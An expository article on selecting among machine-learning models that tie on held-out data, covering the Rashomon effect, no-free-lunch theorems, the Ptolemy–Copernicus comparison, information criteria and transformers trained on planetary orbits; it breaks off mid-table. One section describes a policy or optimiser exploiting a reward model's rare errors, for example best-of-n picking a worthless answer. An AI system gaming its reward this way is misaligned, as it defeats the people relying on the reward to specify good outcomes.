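# Selecting among learned models that fit held-out data equally well

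## What it means for models to fit held-out data equally well

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Developers then test the trained model on held-out data, which are further examples from the same source that they kept back during training. A good score on these data is the usual reason for trusting a model. But many different models can get the same score, and they often behave differently on other inputs. Developers then need some basis other than the score for choosing among them.

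Developers split their data at random into a training part and a held-out part, choose a class of functions (say, all neural networks of a certain design), and run an algorithm that searches the class for weights with a low average loss on the training part. The loss measures how far an output is from the correct one. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The average loss on the held-out part estimates how well the model will do on average, and only on future data from the same source. The estimate is no longer reliable under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner.

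Besides classifiers, the problem affects models that guide action. A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or answers by predicting how much people will prefer them. Developers typically fit it to human comparisons between pairs of answers and test it on held-out comparisons. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a system's state will change, for instance where a robot's arm will be after a motor command. A policy is a rule or trained model that chooses actions or answers. Developers often train a policy to earn high scores from a reward model, or let a search algorithm plan by trying out actions inside a world model.

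### Many models with one score

Breiman (2001) called the multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His main example was linear regression. With 30 variables to choose from, about 140,000 equations use exactly five, and usually many of these have an error within 1% of the lowest. Two such equations may have no variable in common, so they can lead to unrelated conclusions about which variables matter. He found the same effect when he trained a neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from different random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The modeller therefore cannot determine which model generated the data, as Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

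Later work turned the effect into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss $L$ is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one's:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The tolerance is a matter of judgement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends deriving it from confidence intervals on the score, so that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use.

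Underspecification is a closely related idea that applies to the training procedure. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance. They trace failures in deployment to differences in how those models behave outside the held-out data. They compare an underspecified procedure to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has infinitely many solutions and no basis for choosing among them.

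Underspecification is a different fault from training on misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the model with the best held-out score had to use it, and retraining would have reproduced the defect. In an underspecified problem, a sound model may also earn a top score, but the training procedure can't distinguish it from the other top-scoring models and may return any of them.

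### Equal accuracy without agreement

Two models with equal scores on held-out data can still give different answers on it. Suppose two classifiers each sort inputs into two classes with 95% accuracy. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Each is wrong on 5% of inputs, so they can disagree on at most 10%, which happens when they never err on the same input. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that if a classifier's error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier's, the share of examples on which the two disagree is at most $\varepsilon$ plus twice the best classifier's error rate.

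Their toy example reaches that limit. It has 100 points with two yes-or-no features, and a point is positive when exactly one of the features is present. No linear classifier can get more than 75 points right, and four get exactly 75. Any two of the four contradict each other on 50 points, and no point receives the same label from all four. Marx and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a data set of real criminal defendants' records assembled by the news organisation ProPublica. They found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which near-best model was chosen.

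Neural networks show something similar. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random elements of training, such as the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy was about 86%, and the standard deviation within a pool was half a point or less. Yet on up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the Rashomon set gave different labels. This figure is for disagreement between any two networks out of a large pool, whereas a single pair at 86% accuracy can differ on at most 28% of images. The number of near-best models was also a poor guide to how much they disagreed. On tabular data, varying the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets than varying the order of the examples, but with more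 disagreement inside them.

When several models fit held-out data equally well, their scores give little reason to choose the top scorer. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) call that choice arbitrary in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* and point to secondary criteria such as fairness, robustness or ease of interpretation.

### Three kinds of tie

A statistical tie means that the held-out data cannot show which model is better. A model with 95% accuracy on 2,000 held-out examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 2000}$, or about 0.5 percentage points, so a gap of 0.3 points between two such models means very little. (When both models are tested on the same examples, only those on which they differ affect the gap. If they differ on 2% of examples, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points; if they differ on 10%, it is about 0.7.) One of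 the two may well be better, and more data from the same source would reveal it, but reducing the standard error for a single model to 0.1 points takes about 47,500 examples. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish a Rashomon set defined by expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute, from one defined by average loss on a particular validation set, which a model can enter by luck.

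Agreement on the data source only is much harder to resolve. Two models have the same expected loss on the source, and perhaps the same output on every input it will ever yield, but differ on inputs from elsewhere. No number of extra held-out examples will separate their scores. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without additional assumptions, validation performance cannot select the model that will do best under distribution shift.

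If two models give the same output on every possible input, their behaviour gives no reason to choose between them. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. The difference might matter to someone inspecting the network's internals, but it cannot affect anyone who only uses its outputs. When there are too many possible inputs to test, showing that two models agree on all of them requires a proof about the models themselves.

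### Colour and shape

Suppose every red object in the source data is square and has the label "yes", and every blue object is round and has the label "no". Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. Four different rules fit all of this data, and they give different labels only to objects outside it.

| Rule for "yes" | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
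| Red | yes | no | yes | no |
| Square | yes | no | no | yes |
| Red and square | yes | no | no | no |
| Red or square | yes | no | yes | yes |

A million more red squares and blue circles would leave all four rules at 100% accuracy. One labeled red circle would eliminate two of the rules, and one labeled blue square would then eliminate one of the remaining two.

Teney and colleagues describe a similar case in photographs. Birds mostly appear against natural backgrounds and cars in cities, so a network can label most pictures correctly from either the object or its surroundings. The two strategies give different labels for a bird in a street scene. Teney and colleagues also note that shape is not always the right feature to use, since prioritising colour would be sensible for traffic signs. Choosing the right feature requires information beyond the labelled examples.

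### Inductive bias and regularisation

Training on the coloured objects will still return one solution. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well, including the network's design, the starting weights, the search algorithm, and when developers stop training. Regularisation is inductive bias that developers add on purpose, as a term or constraint that penalises some solutions. A common version minimises the loss plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights.

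Such a penalty can break the tie between models, but the model it selects can depend on the choice of units, as the coloured objects show. Red is coded as +1 and blue as −1, square as +1 and circle as −1, and the target is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If the model's score is $w_c \times \text{colour} + w_s \times \text{shape}$, it fits the data exactly whenever $w_c + w_s = 1$. Among these exact fits, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights has $w_c = w_s = 0.5$, and it gives a red circle a score of zero, which is neither "yes" nor "no". If colour is coded as ±2 for the same objects, the condition becomes $2w_c + w_s = 1$, the smallest sum of squared weights is at $w_c = 0.4$ and $w_s = 0.2$, and a red circle scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, a fairly clear "yes".

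A general preference for simple models raises a similar issue. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats a simplicity bias as a substantive assumption about which models are good, and counts the choice of language for describing the models as part of that bias. Regularisation may still be a good reason to prefer a model, but this requires an argument that the penalty suits the problem.

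### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a procedure that needs no such assumption and relies on the data alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves one version by counting. There are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of $m$ inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, each label is the output of exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions. The table above shows the case with four inputs, two labels and two observations. Four rules fit, and for each new object two of them output "yes" and two output "no". A learner that gives every function equal weight therefore stays at chance on unseen inputs, however many examples it has seen.

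Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example in which one answer feels obvious. A function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that it returns its input, so that 0 maps to 0. But $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taken modulo 19, fits the same three points and maps 0 to 9. Held-out data do not remove this ambiguity. If someone draws fitting functions at random until one passes a held-out test, its values on all remaining inputs are still random, because the test only adds a few more points that the function must fit.

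Researchers dispute what the no-free-lunch theorems imply. David Wolpert, who published early versions in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so choosing the model with the best score on held-out data is no more justified in advance than choosing the one with the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject this because the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs, which amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. A weaker result still holds without equal weighting. Any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods also take an explicit class of candidate models as input. Relative to that class, picking the model with the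 lowest error is provably more sensible than picking the one with the highest.

There is also evidence that the actual world is far from the average world in the theorems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all randomly generated labellings are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the full list. Real labellings compress well, and trained networks can compress them, including networks designed for images that Goldblum and colleagues applied to tables of airline delays and advertising clicks. They argue that a single flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can therefore serve many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues would answer that past success cannot be the ultimate justification for such a preference, because working out which bias will suit the next problem is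 itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies.

These positions are compatible, since one is about how well learning works in practice and the other is about what could justify it without prior assumptions. The theorems show that some preference beyond the data is unavoidable, but not that all preferences are equally good or that no tie can be broken on good grounds. Even if simpler models tend to predict better, a general preference for simplicity still doesn't help much with the coloured objects, because "red" and "square" are about equally simple.

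### When something optimises against the model

A tie on held-out data is more harmful when a reward model or world model guides decisions than when a model only predicts. A model used only for prediction has no influence over its inputs, so its rare errors stay rare. But an optimiser searches for inputs with high scores, so it finds those that the model wrongly scores high, even if they are rare.

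Suppose two reward models agree on 999 of every 1,000 answers that a policy might produce. On the remaining one, the first model gives a worthless answer its highest score, while the second scores it correctly. A held-out test on 2,000 answers would contain about two such cases on average, and has about a 13% chance of containing none. The two models are therefore nearly interchangeable as predictors. But suppose the policy draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n. Under the first model, the worthless answer is selected whenever it appears among the $n$, which happens about 10% of the time for $n = 100$ and 63% for $n = 1{,}000$. Training the policy directly on the score could raise the rate further.

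The optimiser also causes its own distribution shift. Suppose a factory earns reward for each object that a reward model labels "yes", and the model depends only on colour. Red paint is cheaper than recutting circles into squares, so the factory fills up with red circles. Colour and shape were correlated in the data because nobody had a reason to separate them, but the reward gives the factory a reason. Planning with a world model has the same weakness. The search also feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs, so a small error at one step can move the next prediction into states that no held-out example covered.

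Not every tie is dangerous. Two models that disagree about much else will lead to the same choice if they rank the same available option first. If the factory could only make red squares and blue circles, it would not matter which of the four rules the reward model had learned.

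## Choosing among stated theories of planetary motion

Astronomers in the late sixteenth century had to choose between two theories that predicted the apparent positions of planets with errors of similar size. Both theories were written down, so astronomers could compare their assumptions as well as their predictions. Comparing assumptions is much harder with neural networks trained on orbits.

In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy put a motionless Earth near the centre of the universe. In his theory, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around Earth on a larger circle. This explains why planets sometimes seem to reverse direction against the stars. To match the planets' varying speed, Ptolemy made the epicycle's centre move at a steady rate as seen from an off-centre point, the equant. In a book of 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus made Earth one of several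 planets that circle the Sun. In his theory, Mars seems to reverse because Earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes it. He still used only uniform circular motions, as ancient physics required, so he also needed small extra circles.

### How accurate the two theories were

Astronomers published tables of predicted planetary positions, called ephemerides, years ahead. An ephemeris was in effect a held-out test, because its author fixed the theory's numbers before the planets reached the listed positions. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calculated where the planets really were and graphed the errors of two leading ephemerides, one based on Ptolemy and one on Copernicus. The errors were about the same size. For Mars, they could reach about 5° under either theory, roughly ten times the width of the full Moon.

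The essay *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, in the review Inference, is more favourable to Copernicus. Between 1564 and 1601, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared both theories with his own observations, and the essay collects these comparisons. Longitude here means position along the Sun's yearly path through the stars, and latitude means distance from that path. The bottom row totals the essay's counts.

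| Tycho's comparisons | Copernicus closer | Ptolemy closer | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude: Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 116 | 30 | 2 |
| Longitude: Sun, Mercury, Venus | 46 | 84 | 5 |
| Longitude: Moon | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Latitude: Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 46 | 84 | 2 |
| Latitude: Mercury, Venus, Moon | 30 | 34 | 2 |
| All | 248 | 240 | 11 |

The totals are nearly equal despite large differences between the theories. Copernicus did much better on the longitudes of the outer planets, often by more than a degree, while Ptolemy did better on their latitudes and on the Sun. The totals also count a margin of two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) the same as one of four degrees, and many entries come from neighbouring nights, when the errors hardly change. The Inference essay concludes that Copernicus was better on balance and that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt his theory.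 That is plausible for an astronomer who cared mostly about the longitudes of the outer planets, but neither theory predicted even those reliably. On 10 August 1593 the Ptolemaic tables put Mars more than 5° too far ahead and the Copernican tables about 4° too far back. According to Gingerich, failures like this lasted a few weeks and recurred every 32 years.

A theory's accuracy in predicting planetary positions could not show whether Earth moves. Tycho proposed that the Sun circles a motionless Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. If the orbits match, this arrangement puts every planet in exactly the same direction from Earth as a Sun-centred one does, so observing more planetary positions could not have distinguished the two.

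### Simplicity and new observations

Counting only the circles that determine longitude, Gingerich finds 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. He calls the claim, common in popular histories, that Copernicus won because he needed only 34 circles where Ptolemy needed 80 a myth. He also recomputed the medieval tables behind the Ptolemaic ephemerides and found that they still used a single epicycle for each outer planet, so astronomers had not spent centuries adding corrections.

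Copernicus's theory was also simpler in that it fixed the relative sizes of the planets' orbits. In Ptolemy's theory, an astronomer can double the size of both of a planet's circles without changing the direction in which the planet appears, so observations of direction cannot determine the relative sizes of the orbits. In Copernicus's theory, every planet's apparent motion depends on Earth's orbit, so astronomers can work out the size of every other orbit relative to Earth's. Gingerich regards this as a profound simplification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several meanings of simplicity, including fewer entities, fewer adjustable parameters and a more unified explanation. Copernicus's theory gave the more unified explanation, although it used slightly more circles than Ptolemy's.

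New kinds of observation eventually made it possible to choose between the theories. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus always stays between Earth and the Sun, so an observer should never see it nearly full. Galileo saw it go through a full set of phases in 1610. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's, in which Venus circles the Sun. If Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly over the year. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of this shift in 1838.

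Most astronomers had accepted a moving Earth long before 1838, largely because of Johannes Kepler and Isaac Newton. Kepler gave up a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, a larger error than he thought Tycho could have made. In 1609 he replaced it with an ellipse, on which the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. His tables reduced the worst errors in predicted planetary positions from degrees to a fraction of a degree. In 1687 Newton derived Kepler's laws, as close approximations, from his laws of motion and one law of gravity, which also applied to the tides, the Moon, comets and falling bodies.

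Copernicus's reasons for his theory were only partly a good guide to the theories that followed. He considered removing the equant, which violated uniform circular motion, a major gain. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nicolaus Copernicus*, his models contained a hidden equant, and Kepler had to reinstate the device to derive his first two laws. In machine learning terms, Copernicus had a strong but wrong inductive bias toward uniform circular motion.

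### Kuhn's criteria, underdetermination and "grue"

In an essay published in 1977, Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings. Kuhn argued that scientists share these criteria but can disagree about how to apply and weigh them. Consistency favoured Ptolemy over Copernicus, because the physics of the time explained a stone's fall by its tendency to move towards the centre of the universe, where Earth was supposed to be. Simplicity favoured either theory, depending on what one counted. Fruitfulness favoured Copernicus, but mostly in hindsight. Even accuracy was open to dispute. As the Inference essay recounts, Kuhn wrote in 1957 that the Copernican tables were better for most purposes, and a few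 years later that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's.

The underdetermination thesis is the claim that evidence doesn't determine which theory to accept. One version, associated with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, is that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. When astronomers failed to find the yearly shift of the stars, Copernicans could keep a moving Earth by supposing that the stars were extremely far away, which turned out to be correct. Another version is that every theory has rivals that fit the same evidence. Some of these ties are temporary, like the one between Tycho's and Copernicus's theories, but others are permanent. Newton recognised that his laws give the same observable motions whether the solar system as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

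Nelson Goodman's "grue" example, from the 1950s, shows why simplicity doesn't resolve underdetermination by itself. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. The definition of "grue" mentions a date and so seems less simple, but which colour words need a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. If a language's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", which is the same with the colours exchanged, its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

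Goodman's answer was to prefer predicates that people have often used in successful predictions. This favours "green" because of its history rather than its simplicity. The same problem can arise for planets. "Planets follow ellipses until 2100 and squares afterwards" fits every observation so far, and we can call it complicated only if our language treats an ellipse as a single shape but not the rule that changes in 2100.

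### Formal criteria for choosing a model

Statisticians have made the trade-off between fit and simplicity precise. They usually compare families of models, such as all ellipses, whose members differ in the values of adjustable parameters. Let $k$ be the number of these parameters, $n$ the number of observations, and $L$ the maximum likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the best-fitting member of the family gives to the observed data. The symbol $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

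$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\ln L.$$

Lower values are better. A better fit reduces the term $-2\ln L$, and each extra parameter adds a penalty, which is 2 in AIC and $\ln n$ in BIC. Take two models fitted to 20 observations, where $\ln 20$ is about 3.0:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters $k$ | 3 | 6 |
| $\ln L$ | −21 | −17 |
| AIC | 6 + 42 = 48 | 12 + 34 = 46 |
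| BIC | 9.0 + 42 = 51.0 | 18.0 + 34 = 52.0 |

B is the better choice by AIC, and A is the better choice by BIC. B's better fit lowers both criteria by 8 points, but its three extra parameters add 6 points to AIC and 9 to BIC. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data, whereas BIC approximates how probable the data are under the family as a whole. Neither margin is large, and AIC is unreliable for such a small sample. A standard correction adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ to AIC, which raises the values to 49.5 for A and 52.5 for B and makes A the better choice.

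Description length measures simplicity in bits. Someone who wants to send the data to a colleague can first send a model $M$ and then the data $D$, encoded with the model's help:

$$\text{total length} = \ell(M) + \ell(D \mid M), \qquad \ell(D \mid M) = -\log_2 p(D \mid M).$$

Here $\ell$ is a length in bits and $p(D \mid M)$ is the probability of the data under the model, so data that are probable under the model need few bits. With $n$ observations, each parameter is usually worth stating to a precision that takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. Apart from terms that this approximation ignores, the total is then BIC divided by $2\ln 2$, which is 36.8 bits for A and 37.5 for B.

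The limiting case is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. No algorithm can compute it for every string, and it depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This change hardly matters for very long strings. But two theories can easily differ in complexity by less than this fixed number, and then changing the language can reverse which one is simpler, as in Goodman's example.

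The marginal likelihood contains a penalty for flexibility without anyone adding one. It averages the likelihood over all values of the parameters $\theta$, weighted by how probable each value was before the data came in:

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta.$$

A flexible family spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it usually assigns less to the one that occurs. For example, the outer planets always seem to reverse direction when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Copernicus's theory implies this, because Earth overtakes an outer planet only when it passes between that planet and the Sun. Ptolemy had to set each planet's motion on its epicycle to match the Sun's motion. Suppose this setting is a free angle, with all 360° equally probable in advance, and only a 2° range fits the observations. The average likelihood is then about 1/180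 of the maximum. A theory that fixes the right angle in advance reaches the maximum, so its likelihood is 180 times as high for one planet and nearly 6 million times as high for three.

This factor depends entirely on treating the angle as free. Ptolemy's defenders could reply that the link with the Sun was part of his theory, which would leave no free angle to average over. Anyone who still objected to three unexplained coincidences would have to give the theory a lower prior probability.

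### Simplicity as a means to accurate prediction

*How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (Forster and Sober, 1994) uses Akaike's result to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. Observations combine a real pattern with noise. The best-fitting curve in a family fits some of the noise too, so its score on those observations overstates how well it will predict new ones. The overstatement grows with the number of adjustable parameters, because more parameters let the curve follow the noise more closely.

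Akaike proved that the average overstatement in $\ln L$ equals $k$ under certain conditions, mainly that the sample is large and that the family contains a good approximation to the truth. Subtracting $k$ gives $\ln L - k$, an estimate of the log-likelihood that the fitted model would get on a new data set of the same size from the same source. In the example above, this estimate is −24 for A and −23 for B. AIC is the estimate multiplied by −2.

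If Forster and Sober are right, a scientist can prefer simple theories without believing that nature is simple. They apply their argument to unified theories and theories with few ad hoc assumptions. The argument is good for fitting curves to noisy data but hard to apply to Copernicus. Counting circles would slightly favour Ptolemy, while counting Earth's orbit once instead of repeating its effect for each planet would favour Copernicus. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a consensus among philosophers that criteria like AIC do not help to reconstruct the preference for Copernicus.

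### Why these criteria cannot break a held-out tie

AIC is useful when nobody has yet tested the fitted models on new data. Suppose an astronomer fixes the parameters of A and B and tests both on 100,000 new observations from the same source. Each model averages a log-likelihood of −1.18 per observation. AIC's estimates had been −24/20 = −1.20 for A and −23/20 = −1.15 for B. If the difference between the models' log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of 0.3 across observations, the standard error of its average is about 0.001. The test is therefore far more precise than AIC's estimates and replaces them.

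Subtracting a complexity penalty from the held-out scores would also be a mistake. The astronomer did not fit B to the new observations, so fitting their noise cannot have inflated its score. If B had fitted noise in the original 20 observations, its predictions would be worse and its held-out score already lower, so a penalty would count the same fault twice.

The same reasoning applies to any argument for preferring simpler models because they predict better on data from the same source. Such an argument gives a reason to expect better predictions, but a large held-out test has already measured how well the models predict. AIC might still help when there are only a few dozen held-out observations, but it adds nothing when the test is large. Neither AIC nor the test measures how the models behave outside that source.

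Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion. For two models and held-out data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The left side is the ratio of the models' probabilities after the test, and the last fraction is the ratio before it. If both models give the held-out data the same likelihood, the middle fraction is 1 and the ratio does not change. Someone who considered A four times as probable as B before the test should still do so afterwards, even after a million observations. The marginal likelihood's built-in penalty may have affected the ratio during fitting, but it has no effect during the test because the parameters now have fixed values and there is nothing left to average over.

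Equal likelihood is a stricter condition than an equal score. Two classifiers with the same error rate can have very different likelihoods if one is more confident when it is wrong. Likelihoods also multiply across observations, so an average difference of 0.0001 in log-likelihood adds up to 10 over 100,000 observations, a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. But if the standard error of that average is 0.001, a difference ten times as large could arise by chance. So when two models are about equally wrong, Bayes' rule can assign near-certainty to one of them largely by luck. Even a real difference shows only which model describes the source slightly better.

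### What justification for simplicity remains

Statistical learning theory offers a different defence of simplicity, which Sterkenburg (2023) sets out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*. It concerns the simplicity of a class of hypotheses rather than of a single hypothesis. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

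If the VC dimension is finite and the training sample is large enough, then with high probability every hypothesis in the class has a training error close to its true error. The hypothesis with the lowest training error is then nearly the best in the class. A class with a lower VC dimension needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that someone who wants strong guarantees has a reason to choose a simple class. But the guarantee is only that the chosen hypothesis is nearly the best in its class, and a simple class may contain nothing accurate, so prior knowledge limits how far to simplify. In the 2026 paper Sterkenburg extends the argument to regularisation, where a learner accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a simpler class.

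Critics have used the same mathematics against Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that a guarantee for a small class holds even if each of its members is very complicated, provided someone chose the class before seeing the data. Sterkenburg's version avoids this objection by making no claim about individual hypotheses. Sterkenburg also acknowledges the complaint that the theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks predict new examples well, and replies that parts of it may survive in a newer theory.

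Neither version of the argument breaks a tie between two trained models. Sterkenburg notes that the theory leaves open which hypothesis to choose when several have the lowest training error, because the guarantee holds for any choice. If the models come from classes of different complexity, a held-out test removes that difference too. For a model fixed before the test, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error rate differs from its error rate on $m$ held-out examples by at most

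$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For $m = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.4 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the complexity of the model or its class. Like any held-out estimate, it applies only to future examples from the same source.

One remaining option is to treat simplicity as a prior, a judgement that simpler models are more probable before any data. A common version halves a model's probability for each additional bit in its description, so a model that is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less probable. This breaks ties, but the prior itself needs a defence. Sober, as Belot quotes him in *Sober as a Judge*, thinks the hard problem is to explain why a theory's simplicity is any evidence about the world. Simple laws have often held up, which is some evidence for the prior, though historians mostly remember the simple laws that did. The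 prior also still depends on the description language, because 10 bits is a small difference compared with the length of most programs that translate between languages.

Karl Popper defended simplicity because simple theories are easier to refute. Three points determine a circle, so a fourth can refute the hypothesis that an orbit is circular. An ellipse takes five points to determine, so refuting an elliptical orbit can take a sixth. It therefore makes sense to try circles before ellipses, as astronomers did. This argument supports testing the simpler family of curves first, but it gives no reason to believe that family is correct. It also no longer favors the simpler model once training has fixed every parameter, because a single sufficiently precise observation can then refute either model.

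The most useful remaining argument concerns extrapolation. With enough epicycles an astronomer can approximate almost any regular path, but epicycles fitted to Mars give no information about a newly discovered comet. Newton's law of gravitation does give such information, because it applies to any body with mass. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut used it to predict that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March, just outside that range. Many philosophers think that such successes confirm a theory more strongly than facts its author already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this view predictivism. The comet is especially informative because its orbit was very unlike those of the planets, so it tested Newton's theory under a kind of distribution shift.

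There is reason to prefer a theory that explains many cases by one mechanism if tests have confirmed the mechanism under varied conditions. Those tests support the preference more than the theory's brevity does, but they do not guarantee that the theory will succeed in new conditions. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Newton's law implied that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus. They tried to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit in the same way and searched for another planet near the Sun, but there was none. Albert Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with general relativity, whose equations are much more complicated than Newton's.

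## Transformers trained to predict planetary orbits

A neural network can predict planetary positions very accurately without learning a usable form of Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions in simulated solar systems from their earlier ones. They wanted to know whether this training had taught the network Newton's mechanics or only patterns like Kepler's ellipses, which describe orbits without explaining them.

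The simulations covered 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and ignored the planets' weak pull on one another. Each sequence contained 1,000 observations, spaced either a week or six months apart. The network had 109 million weights. On held-out solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Compared with a baseline that assumes the planet stays where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

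### Fine-tuning on small new tasks

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its current state, which consists of the planet's mass, the star's mass, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Two sequences of positions can end in the same state even if one is recorded weekly and the other every six months. A network that relied on Newton's mechanics should then give the same answer for both sequences about any quantity that depends only on the state.

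Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a small new data set. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but it differs from an ordinary probe, which reads a quantity from a network's internal activations. It has four steps:

1. Invent a quantity that is a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state, with random weights.
2. Calculate this quantity at one point in each of 100 sequences, and fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
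3. Repeat this with new quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, and run all of them on the same held-out sequences.
4. For each pair of held-out sequences, measure how far apart the copies' outputs are. Compare this with the outputs of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence.

A huge number of functions fit a hundred examples, so a copy's outputs on other sequences depend on its inductive bias. If that bias favoured functions of the state, the copies would give similar outputs for the same pairs as the oracle. But they often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in very similar states. Vafa and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment with simpler systems of two bodies of comparable mass.

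### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives its strength as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas:

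| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
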